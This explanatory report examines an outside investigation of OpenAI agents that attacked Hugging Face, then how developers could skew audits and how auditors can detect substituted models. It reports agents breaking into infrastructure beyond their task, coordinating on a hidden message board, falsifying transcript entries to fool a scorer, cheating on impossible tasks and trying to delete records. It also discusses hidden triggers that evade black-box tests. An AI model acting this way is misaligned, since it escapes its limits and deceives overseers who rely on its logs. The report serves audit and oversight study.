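OpenAI had planned one two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a reconstructed set of about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, a copy of the board with 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files, and the investigators eventually counted over 70,000 messages and files. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions,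 because they were unsure how OpenAI had built the datasets and what was missing, and had had little time to examine the larger ones.

OpenAI invited the investigators back on 5 and 6 August to clear this up. It said it had found the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Such a search finds the most dramatic moments but can easily miss an agent that organised others without touching Hugging Face itself. To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace them to the agents that wrote them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those. Their second draft warned that they might be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the test on roughly 300 messages about the attack, traced a quarter of them, and invited the investigators to return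 on 15 and 16 August.

This time OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the board, which brought the total to about 1,300. The search was similar to one the investigators had proposed, and it left OpenAI little room to choose which agents they saw. The investigators repeated their test with 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely source. If the agents in the dataset had written only 95% of the messages, a sample of 100 would leave at most one untraced about 4% of the time, so the true share is probably higher. But many transcripts had gaps, and the investigators think they had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

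This is a good test because OpenAI did not pick the messages, but both the board and the transcripts came from OpenAI. Comparing them would reveal transcripts that were left out by accident, or that a company withheld while forgetting to remove the matching messages. It would not reveal events that a company removed from both, although nothing suggests that OpenAI did this. It also could not detect agents that never posted on the board.

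The extra data changed the findings. Greenblatt wrote that the investigators' understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" on the last visit (quoted in Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). They learned that "PHASEONE", a label that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an agent, usually one that had coordinated hundreds of others. Until then they had thought it was a stage of some project. They also learned only on the last visit that agents had successfully altered some of the transcripts. If they had published after two days, as planned, they would have missed both facts.

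### No access to the main model

The investigators could not query the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, it had stopped all training and use of the model by 25 July, four days before it agreed terms with the investigators. Disabling a model that has just broken into another company is sensible, and the timing gives no reason to think OpenAI did it to obstruct the investigators.

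Without access to the model, the investigators couldn't run experiments. With access, they could have given it similar tasks that were all solvable, or blocked it from finding other agents, and watched whether it still tried to break out. A transcript records what an agent did and the reasons it wrote down, but those reasons are not always the real causes of its behaviour, and the transcript can't show what the agent would have done under other conditions.

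OpenAI ran a roughly similar experiment after the incident. It built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during hacking tasks, and reports that the instructions and software it uses in its products can cut the rate more than a hundredfold. If this is right, the attack is weaker evidence of risk from OpenAI's products than it might seem. The investigators did not check the result because their agreement excluded safeguards. Supervised access to the research model on an isolated machine might have let them study it safely, but they did not have time to set that up.

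### OpenAI's own model as the analyst

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Three people reading for ten hours a day over six days would have read fewer than four million tokens, which could be the length of a single transcript.

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, although the same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Copies of it searched the transcripts, labelled behaviour, picked out passages for the investigators to read, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators needed OpenAI's help to do this, because the company's filters against hacking interfered at first. They say that a version of the model without those filters was crucial.

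Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes, some of which they did not notice for a while. It left a large amount of data out of one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy of the model to review the case, it wrote that the first copy might have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

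The third problem is that GPT-5.6 Sol might have lied. The investigators saw no specific evidence of this but doubt they would have caught a lie. The model had previously cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was out of bounds, and for this investigation it read thousands of examples of such cooperation.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. A person can verify a quoted message, and a simple text search can count how many transcripts mention the board. Claims about motives depend much more on the model's judgement, and claims that something was rare depend on the model not having missed cases. But one of its searches for deception missed the altered transcripts, and even a later search designed to find them missed cases that the investigators already knew about.

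A model from another developer would have had less in common with the agents under investigation. But the transcripts contained raw reasoning that OpenAI treats as a trade secret, so it was unlikely to send them to a competitor's servers. OpenAI could have run a model with public weights on its own machines, though that model would probably have been less capable. Either model could at least have repeated a sample of the investigation's work to check whether it reached the same conclusions.

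### Transcripts that the agents had altered

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that agents had falsified to show one command running when something else had happened. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" is followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, but OpenAI was not running such a check.

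The model under test had edited the logs, which auditors usually worry the developer might do. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had. But a company can hand over its logs exactly as it recorded them and still unknowingly supply false evidence. A tamper-evident log would not fully solve this, because it can reveal later changes to an entry but not whether the entry was false from the start.

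All the alterations the investigators saw were small and obvious tests. This is only partly reassuring, because obvious alterations are the easiest to find. If the search caught half of the altered transcripts, the true number would be about 190. The investigators argue that there is a large gap between these crude tests and tampering that leaves no trace, so they would have expected to see some attempts in between. They also point out that agents had to take visible steps to set up a false entry, and did not seem interested in disguising their written reasoning.

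That makes large-scale falsification unlikely in the week they studied. Agents later broke into more of OpenAI's infrastructure, between 13 and 19 July, before OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages, but never saw them succeed. But they had no transcripts of the later break-in, so they can't rule out that agents changed the board then.

The best protection is a second record that the agents could not reach, and Hugging Face had one. It announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and published its own post-mortem on 29 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face's account of when it cut off the attackers matches the transcripts. The investigators had no outside record of events entirely inside OpenAI.

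### What OpenAI could change in the report

The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This makes it harder for a company to remove a major finding quietly, since the investigators would have to change the statement. OpenAI still cut some of the context on how it had trained and used the research model, so outsiders learn little about the model behind most of the attack.

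OpenAI also allowed only thirty excerpts of raw reasoning in the public version of the report, although the private version had over 100. The investigators paraphrased many of the others and marked where they were unsure of the meaning. Agents often write their reasoning in clipped fragments that are hard to interpret, so a paraphrase can hide an error that a reader of the original might have noticed. In one case the investigators left out an agent's reasoning about whether falsified entries would fool the scorer, because the passage was not among the thirty and they did not trust their own paraphrase. They did some of the writing away from OpenAI's premises, without the data, and in a few footnotes they acknowledge that they could no longer confirm which agent had written something or how an episode ended.

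OpenAI published its technical report on the same day, 26 August. The investigators had not seen it beforehand, and checking it was outside their scope. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries that the investigators found in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use different records, or if OpenAI was describing other attempts. If the investigators had read a draft, they could have asked OpenAI about this.

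In addition to the redactions, the investigators made changes in response to OpenAI's comments on the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In a footnote they explain that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They knew that a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They say this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

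Few auditors admit this, and it helps readers decide what to discount. Concern about future access could have affected which redactions the investigators fought, how prominently they placed an awkward finding, or how warmly they thanked OpenAI. It is unlikely to have changed their count of agents on the message board.

### Was it a good precedent?

The investigators say the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigations of this kind. Although no law required it, OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way, shared over a thousand transcripts with raw reasoning, and twice invited them back when they reported gaps. As the technology newsletter Platformer points out, OpenAI did not have to make this much detail public, and without the investigators the public would have had to rely mainly on the company's own account.

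Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for inviting respected researchers, but they object that a company with so much at stake chose the investigators and decided what they saw. In an opinion piece quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena call for a federal body that can compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air accidents and can issue subpoenas.

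Subpoena powers would have made a practical difference here. On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for broader datasets and described it as optional. OpenAI said that assembling them would take substantial extra time and chose to go ahead without them, so the investigators had to work with an incomplete set until the third visit. An agency with subpoena powers could have insisted on the broader datasets and followed the agents past 13 July. It also would not have needed to please OpenAI to be invited back. It would still have faced millions of pages of transcripts, some of them false.

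The critics and the investigators largely agree on this. Cotra wrote after publication that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to bring in investigators voluntarily. The company under investigation set a good precedent by sharing raw evidence and letting the auditors come back when it proved incomplete. But it also chose the questions and the dates, which is a poor precedent because the next company to have an incident could cite it to justify equally narrow terms.

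### How well the evidence supports the answers

| Question | Main answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | The research model (about 95% of agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) | Transcripts; OpenAI's word that the research model was not meant for release |
| What instructions did the agents have? | To break into a program using one specified weakness and no other | Transcripts; neither report prints the full instructions |
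| What did they do, and when? | They set up the main board on 8 July and attacked mostly on 11 and 12 July | Messages and transcripts; some technical details from OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| What was their reasoning? | Most wanted to learn how the test was scored | GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of 100 transcripts |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Often from automated checks, rarely from people | GPT-5.6 Sol's searches |
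| Did they collaborate? | Yes, on a large scale | Messages matched to the agents that wrote and read them |
| Did the test contribute? | Yes, because impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat | Transcripts, without experiments |

The evidence is strongest for the attack itself, its rough timing and the collaboration between agents. Thousands of messages match the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them, and Hugging Face independently saw the intrusion. The exact numbers are less certain because the figure of 700 attackers comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's classification. A moderate error in that figure would not change the overall findings.

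OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, but the investigators think most agents wanted information about the scorer, because they had already worked out how to produce the answers and needed to make them look legitimate. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, GPT-5.6 Sol classed 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so most were interested in both. It judged that about 60 were mainly interested in the scorer. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, but their explanation fits what the agents already knew.

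There is also fairly good evidence that impossible tasks played a role. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from this group. The association is strong, but the figures come from OpenAI and don't show how the same model would behave on tasks that are hard but solvable. The claim that agents rarely tried to deceive people has weaker support, because it depends on GPT-5.6 Sol having detected the cases.

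More time with the same material would not have answered the questions that the investigators' terms excluded. The transcripts came almost entirely from one week of one test, so they could not show how training had produced the behaviour or how common it was elsewhere. The terms also did not allow the investigators to assess whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents sooner. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, staff linked suspicious activity to the same kind of test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI says that it hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but they were working for the company.

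## How could a developer shape audit results unnoticed?

The transcripts OpenAI first selected gave the Hugging Face investigators an incomplete picture, though nothing suggests that OpenAI intended this. A developer that wanted to mislead an auditor could make the same kind of selection, and the auditor would struggle to tell whether it was deliberate.

Nobody has publicly shown that a frontier developer (a company that trains some of the most capable models) served an auditor a secretly altered model. The closest documented cases involve public leaderboards and benchmarks, where companies want high scores. In a safety audit, a developer usually benefits if its model scores low on dangerous abilities and reliably refuses harmful requests. These low scores are easy to arrange, because almost any fault in the set-up can make a model fail a task it could have done.

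### Fairwashing

Formal study of this problem began with much simpler models, such as those that help decide who gets a loan or parole. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) imagined a company that fears an audit of its unfair model and looks for a fairer substitute to show the auditor. They define fairwashing as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values.

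Their stand-in is a short list of if-then rules that the company presents as an explanation of its complicated model. The list must have high fidelity, meaning that it gives the same answer as the real model in most cases. It must also be clearly less unfair, where unfairness is the difference between the rates at which two groups get the favourable answer. Their algorithm, LaundryML, searches for lists that minimise

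(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × *K*

Here the error is the share of cases where the list disagrees with the real model, and *K* is the number of rules. The company sets β according to how fair it wants to look, and λ according to how short it wants the list to be. The algorithm produces many candidate lists, and the company picks the most convenient. Using census data on income and criminal records from Florida, the researchers found lists that closely matched the real model but were considerably less unfair.

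Testing such a list on new cases may not expose it. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found that a fairwashed explanation could also justify unfair decisions about people outside the group it was built for.

A stand-in can be both faithful and fairer because, when one group is small, changing a few answers shifts that group's approval rate a lot. Suppose a lender's model approves 50% of 900 majority applicants and 30% of 100 minority applicants, and an auditor tolerates a gap of 5 percentage points. Turning 15 refusals into approvals raises the minority rate to 45%, which is enough to pass, and leaves 98.5% of all answers unchanged. In general, the company must change about *n* × (*d* − ε) answers, where *n* is the size of the smaller group, *d* is the true gap and ε is the tolerated gap. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive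 Model Providers* (2026) derives a bound that grows the same way for a company that alters its answers to a black-box audit.

A company can also change the model itself. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hard manipulation, in which a company edits a finished model's parameters, from soft manipulation, in which it trains many reasonable models and keeps the one with the most convenient answers.

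The researchers prove that a hard edit can reverse one person's result without changing anyone else's, if the model is flexible enough. In its last step, such a model multiplies each number in a list describing a person by a weight and adds up the products. The company needs to change the weights so that one person's total shifts as desired and everyone else's stays the same. Such a change always exists when nobody's list of numbers is a weighted sum of the other people's lists. On four standard datasets, the researchers could reverse any one person's decision, with a single exception, while keeping the model's error within 1% of the best model's.

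An auditor who can only query the model won't notice such an edit, but one who has the training data and code will. Even that auditor will miss soft manipulation, because the disclosed code and data do produce the chosen model. To catch it, the auditor also needs a plan that the company registered before training. These experiments used small prediction models, so the results don't transfer directly to language models. But language model developers also tend to end up with several similar candidates and have to choose one.

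### The endpoint

A developer can identify an auditor's requests because it issued the auditor's API key. Its servers often already treat that key differently, with a higher query quota or some filters switched off. One more rule could send the auditor's requests to another checkpoint, add a hidden instruction, shorten the model's reasoning or put an extra filter on its answers. Volkswagen did something comparable when it programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and reduce their emissions during it.

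An extra filter can make a model look both safer and less able, even if it misses some dangerous answers. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100 attempts, an auditor who tries 300 times has about a 5% chance of never seeing one. A hidden filter that removes nine in ten of those answers raises that chance to about 74%.

The same thing can happen without any intent to deceive. *The name is not the model* points out that the behaviour behind one model name also depends on instructions, filters, software and the route a request takes through the provider's servers. Any of these can change while the name stays the same. The essay reports finding such a difference, but says this does not show that a provider acted deceptively or served different weights.

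If a developer deliberately switched the model that an auditor was testing, it would leave a routing rule in its code and a record of who added it, but an auditor who can only query the model would see neither. Once the model is public, the auditor can repeat its questions from an ordinary account and compare the answers, and some statistical tests can detect altered answers. Even if the answers differ, the developer could say that it had updated the model in the meantime, which is often true.

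### The sandbox and the harness

A developer can make a model look weaker without changing the model itself. In its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluations, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 does better on the company's simulated networks for testing hacking ability when the harness uses compaction, which preserves important context as a job gets longer. An auditor whose harness lacks compaction would underestimate the model. A harness that retries failed actions may also let a model finish a task that it never completes in a simpler harness. Missing files, unreliable tools, short time limits and small token budgets also lower scores.

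Developers have made such mistakes in their own tests, where they had little reason to want a misleading answer. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Meta's set-up for some hacking tests was so poor that other researchers raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. The model turned out not to be dangerous, but Meta's tests had not shown that. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored its Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model. The next version, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in Anthropic's test, so the set-up affected the score far more than the new model did.

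The auditor has a good chance of finding these problems, because they show up in its own transcripts as error messages, missing tools or runs that stop at a limit. The auditor can also raise the budget and see whether the score rises. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, OpenAI recommends that the auditor treat it as a lower bound on the model's ability.

A developer's bad advice about how to test its model is hard to notice. OpenAI asks auditors who test capabilities to run at least a baseline through its Codex harness. Suppose a developer recommended one harness and kept a better one for its own staff. The auditor's transcripts would look normal, and the only evidence would be the higher scores the staff got on the same tasks. The auditor could ask for those scores, but the developer might decline.

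### Logs and transcripts

When an auditor works from the developer's records, the developer can leave out runs that look bad, cut long ones short or replace the model's raw reasoning with a summary. These changes usually make the model look better behaved, but they can also make it look more capable by hiding that some successes came from reward hacking. In METR's test of GPT-5.4, the estimated length of task the model could handle fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when human reviewers found such successes.

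Since GPT-5, METR and Apollo Research have been able to read raw reasoning in their OpenAI evaluations. This is an improvement on summaries, but OpenAI still decides when an auditor needs the raw reasoning.

Records also go missing for ordinary reasons. Companies delete data to protect privacy or save storage, software cuts off long files, and a search for relevant transcripts can miss some of them. Whatever the cause, missing runs may leave gaps in the numbering, and a shortened transcript may contain fewer tokens than the usage record shows for that run. Omissions from a summary leave no such trace, because the summary can still read smoothly. The best check is to compare some summaries with the originals, as long as the auditor chooses which ones.

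### The fine-tuning service

If the developer runs the fine-tuning for an auditor, it decides which training examples to accept, how long the training lasts and how much of the model can change. If it rejects examples about dangerous biology or allows only small changes, an ability may stay hidden, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the model lacks it.

Such limits make sense in an ordinary product. The filters stop customers from training away a model's safeguards, and methods such as reinforcement learning are expensive and hard to run. A developer may give the auditor the standard service without considering what the audit needs.

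Most limits are easy to see, since the service rejects a file or lists the methods it offers. But if the developer ran only half the training the auditor ordered, the model would seem to learn slowly. The auditor could check for this by teaching the model something harmless that it can't already know, such as an invented code, and measuring how well it learns. This test would reveal a general weakness in the service, but not a restriction that applies only to dangerous subjects.

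### The terms of the engagement

A developer can also shape the result before the auditor sends any queries. It can grant access late, which leaves little time to find problems, and set a narrow question that excludes some of them. If it chooses the auditor, it can favour one with gentle methods or the wrong expertise. These choices make a clean report more likely, and readers may take the report as evidence of safety when it mostly reflects how little the auditor could examine.

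Each choice also has innocent explanations. Models change until shortly before release, a narrow question can allow a thorough answer, and few organisations have the skills and security to do the work. The dispute over Apollo's assessment of OpenAI shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge intent. In a reply quoted by Faisal, OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, referred to the "initial access" that OpenAI had intended to give and said discussions were continuing. Nightingale wrote that the access was less than OpenAI's announcement had promised. OpenAI may be trying to limit what Apollo finds, or an ordinary negotiation may have gone badly.

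These choices leave the clearest record because contracts and emails show who asked for what and when, but the auditor may not be allowed to publish those documents.

| Interface | What could change | Likely effect on the result | Innocent explanation | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Checkpoint, settings, hidden instructions, extra filters | Less dangerous ability, more refusals | Updates, routing, wrong version | Routing code and its history; different answers from an ordinary account |
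| Sandbox and harness | Tools, time, token budget, quality of advice | Lower ability | Poor set-up, broken tasks, cost | Errors and limits in transcripts; higher scores in the developer's own tests |
| Logs | Which runs the auditor gets, their length, summaries of reasoning | Better behaviour; sometimes higher ability | Deletion, storage limits, incomplete searches | Gaps in numbering; token counts that don't match |
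| Fine-tuning service | Permitted data and methods, amount of training | Hidden abilities stay hidden | Product safeguards, cost | Rejected files; poor learning on a harmless test |
| Engagement | Timing, questions, choice of auditor | Fewer problems found | Late changes to the model, few qualified auditors | Contracts, emails and dates |

### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

The best-known case of a developer giving a tester a special model involves Meta. Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced that it had scored 1417 there, putting it in second place. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that Meta disclosed in the fine print that the Arena had tested an "experimental chat version" optimised for conversation, which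 was different from the version released to the public.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer and that they had changed their policies, released the results of more than 2,000 comparisons, and added the public version of Maverick to the site. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental model consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The public version came 32nd, according to *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

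Meta said that it experiments with all kinds of custom variants, and denied a separate rumour that it had trained its models on test questions. But when its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, left the company, he told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit." The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, which quotes him, adds that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

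Meta disclosed the special version, although not prominently, and The Verge notes that Meta broke no explicit rule of the Arena. The case also didn't involve a safety auditor. But it shows that a major developer was willing to advertise a score from a model nobody could download. Outsiders noticed because Meta mentioned the special version in its own documents, and they could measure the difference because the released weights were public. An auditor of an unreleased closed model may have neither a disclosure to read nor public weights to test.

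A few weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers could also raise their scores on the Arena by testing many versions. The Arena let a few companies test models privately and publish only the result they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before Llama 4's release, plus 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 private variants on the main leaderboard between January and March.

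Picking the best score inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of two will on average be 0.56 standard deviations too high, and the best of 27 about two standard deviations too high. The researchers tested this by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. On the Arena's scale, a lead of 38 points means voters prefer the higher-scoring model only about 55% of the time, so small differences can move a model many places.

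Most of the researchers had ties to Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. The Arena's operators accepted some of the criticism but disputed some of the numbers. The researchers also couldn't see the final scores of Meta's private variants, so they showed that Meta could pick a lucky result, but not how much it gained.

The same method would work in reverse in a safety audit. A developer could run its own noisy test of dangerous ability on 27 similar checkpoints and give the auditor the one with the lowest score. If the auditor ran fresh tests, the effect of luck on the score would mostly disappear. If it relied on the developer's results, the score would be misleadingly low, even though it was real and came from the model the developer intended to release. To notice this, the auditor would have to know about the other 26 checkpoints.

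### FrontierMath

A developer can also influence a test by paying for it. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns these problems and can see the solutions to all but 50 of them. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3, which set a record on the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had believed only Epoch AI would use them.

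If a developer trains a model on a benchmark's answers, the score rises without a matching rise in ability. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* includes a statement from Epoch that it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI that OpenAI would not use the material for training. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but a verbal agreement has no text for outsiders to check. A promise about training also might not stop a developer from using the problems to choose between checkpoints or improve its harness, and both could raise the score.

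The 50 held-back solutions allow a better check. A model that had memorised answers should do much worse on those problems than on the rest. With only 50 problems, though, the check would miss modest cheating. A model that can solve a quarter of such problems would, in 95% of cases, score between about 13% and 37% on a random set of 50. OpenAI also receives the text of these problems, so it could in principle work out the answers itself.

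Epoch was free to test any model on the problems and publish the results. The contract mainly affected what contributors and readers knew about the sponsor. This in turn affected how skeptical they could be of a record score from the sponsor, which owned the questions.

### How likely is deliberate manipulation?

Developers are under strong pressure to release models on time. The Verge cites a report that Meta repeatedly postponed Llama 4 because it fell short of internal expectations, and a bad audit would be another reason for delay. A developer that shapes audit results may also be unlikely to get caught. An auditor who works through an endpoint can't see a routing rule, and a deliberately weak harness looks like an honest mistake.

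Secret manipulation would probably require several employees to cooperate, and any of them might report it. If 20 people knew and each had an independent 5% chance of speaking out, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one would. With three people, the chance would be about 14%. Preparing a special checkpoint and keeping it hidden would probably involve more people than weakening a harness would. Chou and colleagues point out that a coding agent told simply to optimise some measure could select a convenient model by itself, perhaps without any employee knowing.

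Many people at these companies care about safety. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition about pacing frontier AI development. But if the dismissals have made staff afraid to speak, as the three researchers fear, OpenAI's employees are less likely to expose manipulation than they were before October.

The law discourages some kinds of manipulation more than others. A company that knowingly gives an auditor a false written statement may face claims from investors or customers, and the statement itself would be evidence. Proving that a company chose a small token budget in bad faith is much harder. Chou and colleagues therefore assume that companies will avoid fabrication and prefer manipulations they can describe vaguely, for example as "model search". Developers also may not have to report a manipulated audit to the authorities. Goyal and colleagues note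 that California's SB 53 requires developers to report only narrowly defined critical safety incidents.

Public testing after release is a further deterrent. If a model scored low in an audit of hacking ability and customers then used it for sophisticated attacks, people would ask what the auditor had tested. This deterrent is weaker for models the developer uses only internally, and for the versions without safeguards that auditors test, because the public never gets either.

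A secret switch at the endpoint seems unlikely at present, mainly because developers have safer ways to avoid a bad result. If an audit is voluntary, a developer can decline it, delay access or leave the difficult question out of the agreement, all without lying. Weak set-ups and narrow terms are therefore the more realistic worry. That could change if governments required a model to pass an audit before release, on terms the developer didn't control. The developer would then lose most of its lawful ways to avoid a bad result and have more to gain from cheating.

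## Can an auditor detect altered answers by querying the model?

If a developer secretly switched the model behind an endpoint, an auditor could sometimes detect the switch by asking questions, but would need something to compare the answers with. A long run of harmless answers can mean that the model is safe, that the auditor was unlucky, or that the answers came from a different version.

### Bad luck and altered answers

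If a model helps with a cyberattack once in 1,000 requests on average, an auditor who sends 1,000 independent requests has a 63% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Sending 3,000 requests raises the chance to 95%. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) gives the general rule that an auditor needs about ln(1/η)/ε queries to catch a behaviour of frequency ε with probability 1 − η. For a 95% chance, this is about 3/ε.

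This arithmetic only works if the answers come from the model being audited. If the developer's servers send all the auditor's requests to a version that never helps with cyberattacks, the auditor will find nothing in 3 million requests, just as in 3,000. The extra requests would even mislead the auditor, who after 3 million clean answers would be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million, while customers were getting the dangerous answer once in 1,000 requests.

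More queries help if the switch sends only some of the auditor's requests to the clean version. If it sends nine in ten there, a behaviour that the other version shows once in 1,000 requests would appear in about one in 10,000 of the auditor's requests, and the auditor would need about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it.

A model can cause the same problem without the developer's help if it misbehaves in response to a cue that is rare in tests but common in use. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car tested almost entirely without snow and then sold in a snowy region. If the cue appears in a fraction ε of test prompts and δ of real requests, and changes the rate of harm by *L*, Srivastava proves that in the worst case, any estimate of the real risk from *m* random test prompts will be wrong by at least (δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m* on average. If the cue appears in one test prompt in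 10,000 and half of real requests, and always causes harm, an auditor with 1,000 prompts should expect an error of at least 11 percentage points.

The proof assumes that the model's answers are identical to a safe model's whenever the cue is absent, but it doesn't show how many real models are like this. An auditor who guesses the cue can put it in the test, though guessing may be impossible if someone chose the cue to be hard to find. Srivastava also proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever runs the deployed model could use a secret key to trigger behaviour that no tester with realistic computing power would find.

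### Comparing two endpoints

An auditor is much more likely to detect altered answers if it can get the same model from a second source. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for people who rent an open model from a hosting company and want to know whether they are getting the weights the model's developer published.

The auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted reference copy, several times each because models answer with some randomness. It then measures how similar two answers to a prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. If both sources run the same model, an answer from one should resemble an answer from the other as closely as it resembles a second answer from its own source. The auditor therefore calculates

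(average similarity within the reference's answers) + (average similarity within the endpoint's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, two endpoint answers agree at 12, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer agree at 9. The result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor shuffles all the answers into two random groups and repeats the calculation, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the two sources are the same.

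With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a model that the researchers had compressed or watermarked. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through the training examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Changing a model's weights for one purpose therefore seems to affect its answers to unrelated prompts.

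Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. They found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released, some by about as much as a different model would. A company could fail the test for innocent reasons, such as a badly implemented setting. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but he did the work at Stanford and the team shared nothing with the companies before publication.

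### Providers that try to avoid detection

The hosting companies had no reason to expect this test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied a provider that tries to pass it. Such a provider could send most requests to the genuine model and a few to a cheaper one. When a compressed copy of a large Llama model answered 20% of requests, the equality test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, as often as it would flag an honest one. A provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and use the genuine model only for those.

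Honest providers can also look suspicious. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services, with the models set to choose the most likely token at every step, which should remove randomness. The answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copy, probably because of differences in hardware and software. Token probabilities are a more sensitive guide than text, but a provider can decline to supply them, and the auditor needs its own copy of the model for comparison.

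Newer tests have made mixing harder to hide. The test in *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) could detect a substitute that answered only 10% of requests, using a few hundred requests. It also met its false-alarm standard on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints tested.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) prompt a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern differs even between models from the same developer. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the frequency of each choice with its frequency in a stored set of 5,000 answers from the official endpoint. The auditor tests each question separately, then combines the results so that one very revealing question can outweigh several uninformative ones. The researchers tried this on 16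 current models, substituting each for every other. For the four models whose costs they analysed, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents.

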